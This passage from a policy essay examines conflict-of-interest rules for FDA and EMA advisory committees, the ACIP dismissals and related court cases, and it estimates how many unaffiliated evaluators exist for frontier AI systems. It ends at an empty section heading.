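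The FDA weighs similar factors when it considers waiving the criminal ban. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a 2006 review, described the agency as regularly issuing waivers on two grounds: that the interest was too small to affect the integrity of the adviser's service, and that the need for the adviser outweighed the potential conflict. Officials looked at the type of interest, whose it was and how much it was worth. An outsider can check the size of an interest more easily than the need for the adviser, which depends on how hard the agency looked for somebody else. An official who searched only briefly may sincerely believe that nobody else exists. Congress has both tightened and relaxed the limits on these waivers.

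The rules for members do not cover everyone who speaks at a meeting. At one hearing, many of the public speakers who urged FDA to approve a drug had taken money from its maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, for travel and similar expenses, or represented groups in an allied coalition, according to Yale Journal on Regulation. An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), identified 771 public speakers at committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. Of these, 59% made a statement about their interests, and 63% of those had a financial conflict. About two speakers in five made no such statement, and members cannot discount testimony for a speaker's funding if they don't know who paid.

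### Europe's graded restrictions

EMA's current policy took effect on 1 May 2025. It distinguishes interests from competing interests, which the agency defines as those that may affect someone's impartiality, or that people may reasonably perceive as doing so. The restrictions depend on the kind of interest, when it ended and what the expert would do. The agency is a little more lenient with members of scientific advisory groups because they only advise the committees, whose members take part in formal decisions about medicines. The table gives the main rules for ordinary members.

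| Interest in a drug company | Committee member | Advisory group member |
|---|---|---|
| Current job or shares | No part in any agency work | No part in any agency work |
| Job that ended within three years | No part in work on that company's medicines | Same |
| Current consultancy on a particular product | No part in any agency work | No part in work on that product or others for the same condition |
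| Consultancy on a particular product that ended within three years | No part in work on that product | Same |
| Current role running a company's clinical trial | No part in work on that product or others for the same condition | Same |
| Shares already sold | No restriction | No restriction |
| Company grant to the expert's institution | No restriction | No restriction |
| Direct interest held by a partner, parent or child | No part in work on that company's medicines | Same |

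Stricter limits apply to committee chairs and to rapporteurs, the members who lead the assessment of a medicine. A chair may not have worked for or advised any drug company in the past three years.

Shares stop counting on the day they are sold, while a consultancy counts for three years. This distinction is sensible, because someone who has sold their shares no longer gains from the company's success, but a former consultant may still feel friendly towards the people they worked with. The rule on grants is harder to justify. An ordinary member whose own research is supported by a current company grant may still vote on that company's drugs, yet a laboratory head who has to find six salaries each year may depend on the company far more than someone who gave it two days of advice. The reason is probably practical, since companies fund a great deal of university medicine and a ban would remove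 many of the people who know it best.

The policy also covers prospective jobs, which the National Academies' list leaves out. Members must tell the agency immediately if they intend to work for a company, whether or not they have signed a contract, and from that date they can no longer take part in the agency's work.

If the few people with the expertise EMA needs all have disqualifying interests, it can invite one as an "expert witness", but it does not grant American-style waivers. The witness may give written or oral evidence and attend the part of the meeting where the company is present and can also question them. The witness leaves before members deliberate. This works well for a committee that needs someone's knowledge more than their vote, and other small fields could copy it with few extra resources.

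### One adviser under both systems

Suppose a company called Alder wants approval for a heart-failure drug, and a rival called Birch already sells one. A cardiologist with three ties to these companies has offered to advise. She was a paid consultant to Alder on this drug until two years ago. Alder gives her university a grant that supports her laboratory work on how heart muscle ages. She also owns $60,000 of Birch shares.

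In Europe, the shares alone would keep her out of all EMA work, including work on medicines unrelated to the heart. If she sold them, she could join at once, but she would have to stay out of the discussion and vote on Alder's drug for another year, until three years had passed since her consultancy. The grant would not restrict her as an ordinary member, though she could not be rapporteur for any Alder medicine. But if the grant paid for her to help develop a medicine under an agreement with Alder, the agency would classify it as a direct interest and keep her off its committees until it ended.

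In the United States, the shares would again be the first obstacle, because approval of Alder's drug would probably take sales from Birch. She could sell them, stand aside or ask for a waiver, but FDA would find a waiver hard to justify when she could remove the conflict by selling. Her consultancy ended more than a year ago, so the impartiality rule would not apply to it automatically, but FDA could still decide that her work on this drug would make a reasonable person question her impartiality. For the grant, officials would have to consider whether the decision could affect the university's funding and how the relationship would look. If they were satisfied, she could vote on the drug she had helped Alder develop. Under the European rules, she would have to wait another year before she could discuss it.

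The European result is also odd. Once she had sold her shares, the rules for ordinary members would apparently let her take part in a decision on a new heart drug from Birch, although she had recently advised Birch's competitor. She could not lead the assessment. EMA can add restrictions in individual cases, and this would be a good case for them.

An advantage of the European rules is that an adviser can largely work out for herself whether she may take part before she volunteers. The American rules allow more attention to the particular person and meeting, which helps when the facts are unusual, but outsiders have to trust a judgment they can't easily reproduce.

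### How advisers with ties have voted

All these restrictions assume that ties affect votes. Drug committees are a good place to check this, because members vote openly and FDA keeps records of their interests. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, FDA's drug centre was approving 25 to 30 new chemical entities a year. In 2001, committees met before only 21% of those approvals, or perhaps five or six. The drugs that go to committee tend to be the harder cases, so a modest bias could matter more there than across all drugs.

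The largest study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), covered 15 years of meetings. It found that members whose only financial ties were to the company sponsoring the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias, which the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), whose journal published the study, called surprising. Pham-Kanter reports almost 16,000 votes by 1,379 committee members at about 380 meetings, or about 11 or 12 votes per member. A member who thinks a drug works will probably say so in answer to several related questions, so the votes provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest, though still a lot.

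Advisers with more company ties may be less biased. A consultant with six clients risks less of their income by annoying one of them than a consultant with only one client does. Some of the six probably compete with each other, so a vote that pleases the sponsor may displease another client. Officials who could work for any of ten firms similarly have less reason to do favours for one. Companies also compete to hire the most respected specialists, so having many clients may be a sign of skill. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the same committees, therefore used a statistical model of voting to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias.

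The consulting work may not have caused the favourable votes. A company is likely to hire experts who already believe in its approach, and they would have voted for the drug without being paid. The panel still leans towards the sponsor, but if prior belief is the cause, adding a sceptic may do as much good as removing the consultant.

Relias Media quoted Pham-Kanter as warning against "a simple tally of financial ties as a measure of badness". She has a strong point, because a rule that counted ties would exclude an expert with six clients and admit one with a single client, who on her evidence is more worrying. But this is weak support for filling a committee with people who work for all the companies. They may not favour any one company but still side with the industry on questions where all the companies want the same answer, such as how much testing is reasonable.

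Other researchers have concluded that conflicts of interest do little to change the results of committee votes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on one such paper, published a few months after Pham-Kanter's. Both findings can be true, because bias can affect individual votes but seldom change the committee's decision.

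### How much three votes can change

On a panel of twelve, seven votes make a majority. This example assumes that each member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for the drug, and that an exclusive tie to the sponsor raises this to 60%. Both figures are invented. The calculation also assumes that members vote independently.

If no members have company ties, the chance of at least seven votes in favour is 38.7%. It is below half because the panel will split six to six 22.6% of the time. If three members have ties, the chances that none, one, two or all three vote for the drug are 6.4%, 28.8%, 43.2% and 21.6%. The other nine must then supply at least seven, six, five or four votes, and the chances of that are 9.0%, 25.4%, 50.0% and 74.6%. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a 45.6% chance of at least seven votes in favour.

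| Chance that each of nine untied members votes yes | Chance for each of the other three | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 45.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 88.2% |
| 70% | 80% | 91.9% |
| 55% | 60% | 56.2% |

So the three tied members would change the result about seven times in a hundred in an evenly balanced case, and less than four times in a hundred when most members already like the drug. An analyst could easily miss effects this small in the outcomes of a few hundred meetings but still find the bias behind them in thousands of individual votes.

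The last row of the table partly relaxes the assumption of independence. The three members now argue for the drug as well as vote for it, and their arguments raise each colleague's chance of voting yes from 50% to 55%. The chance of a majority rises to 56.2%, so this slight persuasion adds more to that chance than their own three votes do. This is a good reason to keep conflicted members out of the discussion as well as the vote, as EMA does.

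Removing the three without replacing them also changes the chance of a majority in favor. If each of the nine remaining members has a 50% chance of voting yes, a majority will vote yes half the time, because nine votes can't tie the way twelve can. An agency that recuses members should therefore replace them, or at least decide beforehand how many yes votes it will treat as a recommendation.

The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees' votes. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, it agreed with them in most cases between 2010 and 2021, and when they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. It also consulted committees less often as the period went on, and careful rules about members protect fewer decisions if the agency holds fewer meetings.

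The rules also have gaps. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that FDA has concentrated on its scientific members and paid less attention to those who speak for patients and consumers. Such a representative may take no company money personally but still be active in a charity that could not survive without it. Anyone who wants FDA to close this gap will have to persuade an agency without a permanent head. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination as commissioner on 17 November 2026, according to *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is presiding over a public health disaster* (2026), an opinion column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The column also reported Senator Bill Cassidy's warning that a succession of acting commissioners may have less independence than one confirmed by the Senate.

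### Two European judgments on impartiality

Voting studies measure averages, so they can't establish how one member would have voted without company ties. A company that loses its case before a committee therefore has little hope of proving that a particular expert was biased. The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide what such a company must show instead, and which experts it can object to.

In the earlier case, the Spanish company Pharma Mar applied to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a rare blood cancer. EMA's committee gave a negative opinion, and the European Commission refused the application. Baker McKenzie's *The Court of Justice of the EU issues judgment* (2023) recounts that Pharma Mar objected to two experts in the oncology advisory group that had taken part in the assessment. The EU's General Court agreed that there was a conflict of interest and annulled the refusal. Germany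 and Estonia appealed. In June 2023 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling because the General Court had wrongly treated experts from a university hospital as employees of a drug company, according to the Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment* (2023).

Whether EMA treats hospitals as drug companies greatly affects its supply of experts. Hospitals run trials, and some make their own treatments, so the comparison has some basis. But doctors who treat a rare cancer work mainly in large hospitals. If EMA had to treat all of those hospitals as drug companies, it would lose many of the people who had ever seen the disease.

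The second case concerned Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence made by the French laboratory D & A Pharma. EMA's committee gave a negative opinion and reached the same conclusion when D & A Pharma asked for a re-examination. The Commission refused authorisation in July 2020. Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-291/22 P of 14 March 2024* (2024) sets out how D & A Pharma complained that experts whom the committee had consulted were not impartial, and lost in the General Court. The Court of Justice sided with the company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), EMA must ensure that its experts have no conflict of interest, and it can't avoid that duty by requiring the applicant to prove a member's bias.

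The standard is objective. A conflict can arise from what Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024) calls a "mere overlapping of functions", whatever the expert's personal conduct, and one conflicted person in a group that the committee consults is enough to compromise the committee's impartiality. Consulting for a company, or running its clinical trial, could therefore disqualify an expert from assessing a potential rival's product. This is the right approach if the purpose is to protect trust, because outsiders can rarely establish a motive, which is the reason the National Academies give for setting rules in advance.

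The judgment disrupted a drug review within days. EMA's neurology group had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment, to advise on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug from Eisai and Biogen. By 22 March the agency had annulled the group's advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the decision, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. A legal analysis by Lexis+ predicted more difficulty with rare diseases, where qualified experts are few and most of them inevitably advise companies or run their trials.

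The two judgments are compatible because they address different questions. Working at a hospital does not make a doctor a company employee, but she can be disqualified if she works for a rival company, whichever hospital employs her. EMA revised its policy to reflect both judgments. It now treats a hospital or university unit like a drug company if the unit develops, manufactures or applies to sell medicines, but it does not treat the rest of the institution that way. A haematologist can therefore advise the agency even if colleagues in another unit of her hospital manufacture a cell therapy, provided she takes no part in her hospital's own applications.

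The agency says it must balance two duties under EU law, to use impartial experts and to obtain the best possible scientific advice. In its response to the draft, the drug companies' European federation supported that balance and stressed expertise (EFPIA, 2024). Companies have an interest in advisers who are used to working with them. But they also want to exclude rivals' consultants, as D & A Pharma's case shows, so their support for loose rules has limits.

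### The removal of America's vaccine advisers

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) over alleged conflicts of interest and chose their replacements himself. ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. It has unusual power for an advisory body because most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients.

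Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026) report in *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* that Kennedy had called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". They also note that its members had disclosed their conflicts in detail. Vaccine experts can have ties to manufacturers, and a committee whose votes create a guaranteed market should look hard for them. But Kennedy's charge covered the whole committee. To test it, an investigator would need to know which members had ties to the makers of vaccines that came to a vote, how large those ties were, and whether those members had recused themselves. With such evidence, a secretary could have removed or recused only the members concerned. Kennedy dismissed all 17, treating any without ties the same as a company's paid consultant.

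Supporters also alleged bias. The lawyer Aaron Siri, in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, wrote that the old members cared almost entirely about promoting vaccines and hardly at all about safety, and that the new appointments moved the committee somewhat towards balance. Kennedy could have answered that complaint by adding well-qualified members with other opinions.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 the federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended the new committee's votes. He relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such bodies to be fairly balanced, and on ACIP's own charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines. Only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful experience of the subject. Murphy wrote that "a committee of non-experts" could not represent a fair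 balance of scientific opinion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge blocks Kennedy’s overhaul of childhood vaccine policies*. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a Your Local Epidemiologist newsletter that welcomed the ruling, added that Kennedy had replaced the members in about two days, without the usual outreach and vetting.

The government's lawyers argued that ACIP was "purely advisory" and that Kennedy was entitled to change the childhood vaccine schedule without its vote, according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). Robert Malone, one of the new members, made a better argument from precedent in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone). He wrote that the Biden administration had replaced all the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection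 Agency in 2021, and that a court had rejected a challenge to the move. If that is right, replacing a whole committee is not unlawful in itself. The precedent does not answer Murphy's objection, which concerned the people Kennedy appointed.

Another appointee, Retsef Levi, doubted that a judge was qualified to assess the members' credentials, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. Judges aren't immunologists, and it would be unwise to let them choose between two competent vaccine researchers, but checking whether members have the background a charter requires is much simpler. The government could have made that check easier. Siri complained that its lawyers did not submit the members' CVs or other evidence of their experience, so Murphy had to decide on the record he had. An agency can better defend its appointments, whoever objects, if it keeps a short written record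 of the expertise it needed and how each person supplies it.

The government appealed only the order against the 13 appointees, not the rulings on the vaccine schedule and the committee's votes. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer said that any new committee would end up back in court. The judges had doubts about Murphy's order. Chief Judge David Barron said that it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The appeal was still pending in November.

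ACIP has not met since December 2025. Most familiar vaccines are still free because its earlier recommendations remain in force, but nobody can add new ones. FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, private insurers don't have to pay for it without ACIP's recommendation, which mainly affects people under 65, who are too young for Medicare, the public insurance scheme. The CDC called for new nominations on 30 October, and the next meeting is due on 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

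## Testing the claim that no unaffiliated expert can be found

Agencies often defend a waiver by saying that nobody else has the necessary expertise. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted Scientists*, described the underlying difficulty as a "shared pool" dilemma, because governments and companies want the same scientists. The difficulty is real, but it does not mean that every scientist in the pool has disqualifying ties. An agency can find out by counting:

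1. Write down the tasks that the expert must do and what would show that someone can do them.
2. List everyone who meets that standard, before looking at anyone's ties.
3. Apply one written conflict rule to every name, and note which part of the rule excludes each person.
4. Ask the people who remain whether they would serve, and tell them the pay and the hours.
5. Compare the number who say yes with the number of posts.

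A careless search fails at the second step. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees*, a review by the audit office of Congress, reports that FDA officials generally thought word of mouth was the most effective way to recruit committee members, but that it produced a limited number of nominations. People also tend to recommend those they already work with. An official who asks six of a company's consultants for names may well get a list of its other consultants.

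An outsider can use the notes from each step to see where the pool shrank. If 60 people pass the conflict rule and 55 of them decline, the problem is the pay or the workload, and loosening the conflict rule would help very little. FDA already publishes some of these figures. Its *FY 2014 Annual Report* gives the number of vacancies on each committee, the nominations received and the nominees willing to serve, and its *FY24 Annual Report* does too.

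### How the criteria can create a shortage

When a standard of competence is vague, such as "a leading authority", officials have to judge candidates by reputation, which companies also use when hiring. A standard can also require industry ties without mentioning them. If an AI office asks for three years' experience of testing unreleased frontier models, nearly every candidate will have worked for a frontier AI company or for an evaluator that needs such a company's cooperation. The office would truthfully report that it could find nobody unaffiliated.

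An expert body could ask for someone who can design a test of whether a model helps a novice break into a computer network, and who can tell when the model has cheated on it. A capable security specialist might meet this requirement without ever having seen an unreleased model. Checking whether a candidate has these skills takes only a few days. METR, the non-profit evaluator, uses take-home tests and a working trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page.

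The conflict rule can also create a shortage. Suppose 300 people in a country are competent to assess a product that five companies make. Of these, 210 have ties to at least one company, with an average of 1.4 companies each. That makes 294 ties, or about 59 per company if they are evenly spread. Excluding everyone with a tie to any of the companies leaves 90 people, while excluding only those with ties to the company under review leaves about 241.

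The next table adds two complications. In the first, half the field (150 people) has a tie to the largest company, and the remaining 144 ties are to the other four companies, 36 each. In the second, the rule also excludes anyone who owns shares in a rival of the company under review. The bottom row assumes that 40% of people whose only ties are to rivals own such shares.

| Conflict rule | Even spread of ties | Clustered ties, largest company under review | Clustered ties, smaller company under review |
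|---|---|---|---|
| No tie to any of the five | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| No tie to the company under review | 241 | 150 | 264 |
| No tie to that company and no shares in a rival | 181 | 126 | 194 |

If the regulator reviews each company equally often, clustering does not change the average of 241 people left by the narrower rule. But a company that employs or pays half the field probably makes the products that most need attention, so the regulator will often have only 150 people to choose from. In the extreme case, where all 210 have a tie to the largest company, the narrower rule leaves the same 90 people as the total ban whenever that company is under review.

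If all five companies compete and the rule counts every tie to a rival, including consultancies and research grants, it in effect bans any tie to any of them. The Court of Justice's judgment on Hopveus, which allowed work for a potential rival to disqualify an expert, could have roughly this effect in a field with few companies. Shares are easier to deal with, since the 60 or so people that the bottom row removes in the even case could sell theirs and return to the pool.

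These figures apply to an adviser who sits on one review at a time. To fill a permanent post overseeing all five companies, the regulator must either choose from the 90 or accept frequent recusals.

The pool shrinks again because some eligible people will not want to serve. If a third of the people in each group would serve, the total ban leaves 30 people and the company-specific ban leaves 80. The proportions may well differ, though, because people with well-paid company work have more to lose. If half the people without ties would serve but only one in six of the others, the total ban leaves 45 and the company-specific ban about 70. Relaxing the rule then adds 25 people rather than 50, so an agency should find out who is willing before deciding that it needs the looser rule.

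### The search for substitutes at FDA

The consulting firm Eastern Research Group carried out much of this test for the FDA. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) first looked at 124 standing members who attended 16 recent meetings. Of these members, 32 had waivers for financial conflicts. The researchers scored everyone's expertise from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and the H-index (the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers each cited at least *h* times).

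Members with waivers scored 0.40 on average for expertise, against 0.31 for the rest. The difference was statistically significant, and a member would need about 260 more publications to raise their score by that much, other things being equal. This supports the idea of a shared pool. But the size of a member's conflict had no clear relationship to expertise, so FDA could probably have refused the largest conflicts without disproportionately losing its best advisers.

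The researchers then looked for people who could have replaced 17 of the members who held waivers at the four meetings with the most waivers. They searched databases for heavily published authors in each specialty, examined about 212 people more closely and chose 70. The work took about 88 hours. FDA staff searched the candidates' papers for statements about financial interests and found that 32 had disclosed a financial conflict, 30 had said they had none, and five had only indirect support from a company, such as a grant. They found nothing either way for the other three.

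| Specialty | Members to replace | Candidates | Candidates who stated no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Endocrinology | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Neurology | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Lung disease and asthma | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Health literacy | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Biostatistics | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Oncology nursing | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Cancer, blood disease and urology | 3 | 12 | 6 |

The search found too few candidates without conflicts only in pharmacology. However, FDA had run the same search on the 17 sitting members, all of whom were known to have conflicts, and it found disclosures for only 11. Three members had stated in print that they had no conflicts. If the search missed conflicts among the candidates at the same rate, about 49 of them had conflicts rather than the 32 it found, which leaves roughly 20 without a conflict to fill 17 places. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on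 only 17 people. The search also overcounted conflicts, because it included financial relationships with any drug company, while a member needs a waiver only for interests that the particular meeting could affect.

Nobody contacted the candidates. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that a committee without conflicts was "speculative" and would cost more to recruit, and that the extra screening could delay important decisions. Public interest groups read the same data and told the FDA commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). One critic, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, said the data showed the opposite of what FDA claimed, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007).

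The study doesn't justify the word "easily", because nobody had asked any of the candidates to serve. It gives even less support to the claim that FDA had no alternative. The agency would have learned more from thirty telephone calls than from the argument that followed.

The study also set a demanding standard. The researchers generally looked for substitutes who scored at least 0.40, although they relaxed this in a few specialties where such people were scarce. Nine of the 17 members to be replaced scored below 0.40, as did the average member without a waiver, and members without waivers made up 74% of the sample. The researchers started their search with the most published authors, whom companies were most likely to have approached already. A list of competent but less prominent specialists might well have contained fewer conflicts. The score also did not measure knowledge of the particular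 drug under discussion, so an expert with a modest record could have been the right person for a particular meeting.

Some of the conflicts the FDA waived were rather remote. A professor could need a waiver because her university owned shares in a drug company, even if she owned none. Counting her as a conflicted expert alongside a company's paid consultant makes the field look more dependent on industry than it is.

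### The cap on waivers

Congress tightened the rules that same year. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act took effect on 1 October 2007 and allowed FDA to waive a financial conflict only if the committee needed the member's essential expertise. It also capped the rate of waivers. The text published by the Government Publishing Office sets the cap at 90% of a base rate in fiscal year 2009, 85% in 2010, 80% in 2011 and 75% in 2012. With a hypothetical base of 20 waivers per 100 places, FDA could have granted 18 per 100 in 2009 and 15 per 100 in 2012.

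Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reported that FDA found recruitment harder after the change, and critics of the law blamed it for empty seats. A quarter of committee seats were vacant in October 2010, against an agency goal of 10%. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Advisory Committee Vacancies and Interests* (2012) reported that the rate had fallen to 20% by March 2012, with 116 vacancies on the committees for drugs, biological products and devices. FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Panel Vacancies Fill As Hill Pushes Softer Conflict Rules* (2011) described a steeper fall, from 35% to 20%. The improvement was not steady, since Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* put the rate as high as 24% at some point in fiscal 2012.

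Margaret Hamburg, then FDA commissioner, changed her position as the seats filled. In July 2011 she stressed that the agency must be able to get the experts it needed. *FDA Retreats From Earlier Advocacy of COI Rule Changes* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that in February 2012 she told a congressional hearing that she saw no major areas "where a legislative fix is required". Congress removed the cap anyway in section 1142 of a 2012 law, described in Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012), and the change took effect that October.

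Congress tightened the cap year by year and then abolished it, creating a kind of natural experiment. Vacancies fell as the cap tightened, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had made committees impossible to staff. Recruitment problems also continued after the cap ended, and a later Pink Sheet headline described senior officials as still lamenting those problems. GAO thought FDA might have eased its difficulties by searching more widely for candidates, and the fall in vacancies fits that explanation.

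But the experiment has no comparison group. FDA may have recruited harder because of the political pressure, and might have filled more seats without the cap. Vacancy rates also don't measure whether the new members were as good as the people they replaced. If FDA granted fewer waivers than the law allowed, the cap itself excluded nobody, although the stricter test of essential expertise could still have discouraged candidates.

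Vacancies are also a poor measure of what the cap restricted. A waiver covers a particular meeting, while a vacancy is an empty seat on the standing committee. FDA can also bring in temporary members. Temporary members made up 42% of the 1,218 participants in the 2004 and 2006 meetings that GAO examined. At the cancer committee's meeting in September 2006, Ackerley and colleagues counted 13 temporary voting members and six ordinary standing members.

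The workload, which is unrelated to conflict-of-interest rules, may also have deterred people. The cancer committee had seven meetings planned for 2012, over 14 days, a lot to ask of a practising oncologist.

### How many people can evaluate frontier AI

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that her organisation was short of talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

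METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a more positive account of the organisation's hiring. It mentions "strong interest from candidates" and says that METR hired researchers from top doctoral programmes and made some of its best contractors permanent. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can hire excellent people every month and still fall far short of the size it wants, especially if few applicants pass its tests. Barnes's remark is good evidence that too few people meet METR's standard for it to reach its preferred size, but weaker evidence about whether a government office could fill eight posts.

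The salary comparison is also incomplete because it leaves out shares. METR says its base pay is competitive with that of the top AI companies, but it cannot offer shares. An engineer who leaves a company whose value is rising fast may give up more in shares than in salary. According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more company staff would accept that loss if a clear system of regulation existed. This is plausible, since people may hesitate to leave a secure career for work that no law requires anyone to use.

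Money seems to be the smaller obstacle for the best-known evaluators. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million. AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per employee per year, including all other costs. At that rate, METR's new money would pay for about 150 person-years of work. METR's costs are probably higher, but even at double the rate it could pay 35 people for two years.

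The size of the field is harder to estimate. If Andrew Freedman's few dozen organisations number 36, and their average size is between AVERI's and METR's, they employ about 500 to 1,260 people. If half of those do technical work, the field has 250 to 630 technical evaluators. This estimate is rough, and METR may be larger than most. It also leaves out government offices, most academics and everyone inside the AI companies. The last group is large, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it, according to 金融界. Not all of them could evaluate a model, but those who can may outnumber the independent specialists.

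The number of unaffiliated evaluators depends on what counts as an affiliation. METR accepts no money from frontier AI companies or their staff, but it accepts free computing power from the companies and works with them to test unreleased models. AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of such companies, though not from executives. Both groups would qualify as unaffiliated if only company money counted, but METR would not if free computing power also counted, and AVERI would not if employees' donations did.

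Whether such a pool is too small also depends on the number of posts. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a bill before the Massachusetts legislature that would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Suppose that five companies each need three such evaluations a year, and that each evaluation takes eight people two months. That is 240 months of work a year, enough for 20 full-time staff. If each company also had six evaluators working inside it, the total would be 50 people, not counting those needed for the annual audits or for extra evaluations at companies with several models.

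If the proportions from the 300-person example hold for the 250 to 630 technical evaluators, a ban on any tie leaves 30% of them. If a third of those are willing, the pool is 25 to 63 people, which is too close to 50 to say whether there is a shortage. A ban only on ties to the company under review leaves about 80%, and a willing pool of roughly 67 to 169. So the claim that frontier AI has no independent evaluators could be nearly true or clearly false, depending on which of these two reasonable rules applies. These totals also don't show shortages in particular subjects, since a specialist in biological weapons can't stand in for one in hacking.

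Many of these people already have jobs in evaluation, and moving them to a new auditor would leave a gap elsewhere. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". AVERI's Nat Purser called continuing audits "a really intensive ask" but did not think the difficulty insurmountable. That seems about right for a system that grows over several years, but a law that demanded full audits within months would probably lead to superficial ones.

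### Ways to enlarge the pool

A regulator that finds too few people can widen its search, change its rule or help produce more experts. The times in this table are rough estimates for an office that already has the money and legal authority to act.

| Measure | Time before it helps | Likely effect on ties |
|---|---|---|
| Wider advertising and open nominations | 1–3 months | Reaches people outside the usual circle |
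| Part-time work for academics | 2–4 months | Some have company grants or free computing power |
| Secondment from a frontier AI company | 1–3 months | The expert still has a job waiting at the company |
| Secondment from a university or another public agency | 2–6 months | Usually weaker ties |
| Higher pay | 3–9 months | Attracts company staff, whose ties are recent |
| Conversion of people from adjacent professions | 6–12 months | Often no AI ties at all |
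| Short training programmes | 6–18 months | Few ties at first, but companies will recruit the graduates |
| New doctoral programmes | 4–6 years | Depends on who pays for the research |

Higher pay can quickly help one employer hire, but it doesn't necessarily give the field more evaluators. If METR hires an evaluator from another non-profit, the total stays the same. Pay increases the total only when it attracts people who aren't already evaluators, and the nearest candidates with the right skills work for the companies being evaluated. A cooling-off period could make them independent enough to serve, but they would have to sit idle or do other work until it ended.

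Secondment, in which an employer lends an employee for a fixed time, is faster still. A company engineer could start within weeks and would know the systems well. But the company would be both the engineer's current employer and the one they expect to return to. It makes more sense to borrow a statistician from a drug regulator, or a security specialist from a defence agency, and pair them with an experienced AI evaluator.

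Adjacent professions are probably the most promising source of staff for an office that can wait a year. Security testers know how to attack computer systems, and aviation and nuclear engineers know how to judge claims that a dangerous technology is safe. They would have to learn how language models behave and why test results can mislead, which is easier than learning a whole profession. An office could hire two or three of them for each AI specialist, so that the scarce specialists spend their time on the parts of an evaluation that only they can do.

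Training takes longer, and Irwin warns that many people underestimate how long. Even if the field doubled every year, it would need about 3.3 years to reach the tenfold growth Parikh hopes for. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill that allows for this delay. Jacobs told Irwin that under the bill, the government would do some of the auditing while independent organisations build up their staff. That would help those organisations, but the government would need some of the same specialists first.

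## Setting rules for officials who leave for industry

An agency that recruits scarce experts must also decide what they may do when they leave. Strict exit rules may protect its decisions but deter future recruits. To balance these effects, the agency needs to know how many people leave for industry and whether the prospect of an industry job affects their work. Some of the best evidence on both questions comes from the FDA's drug reviewers.

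### How many drug reviewers go to industry

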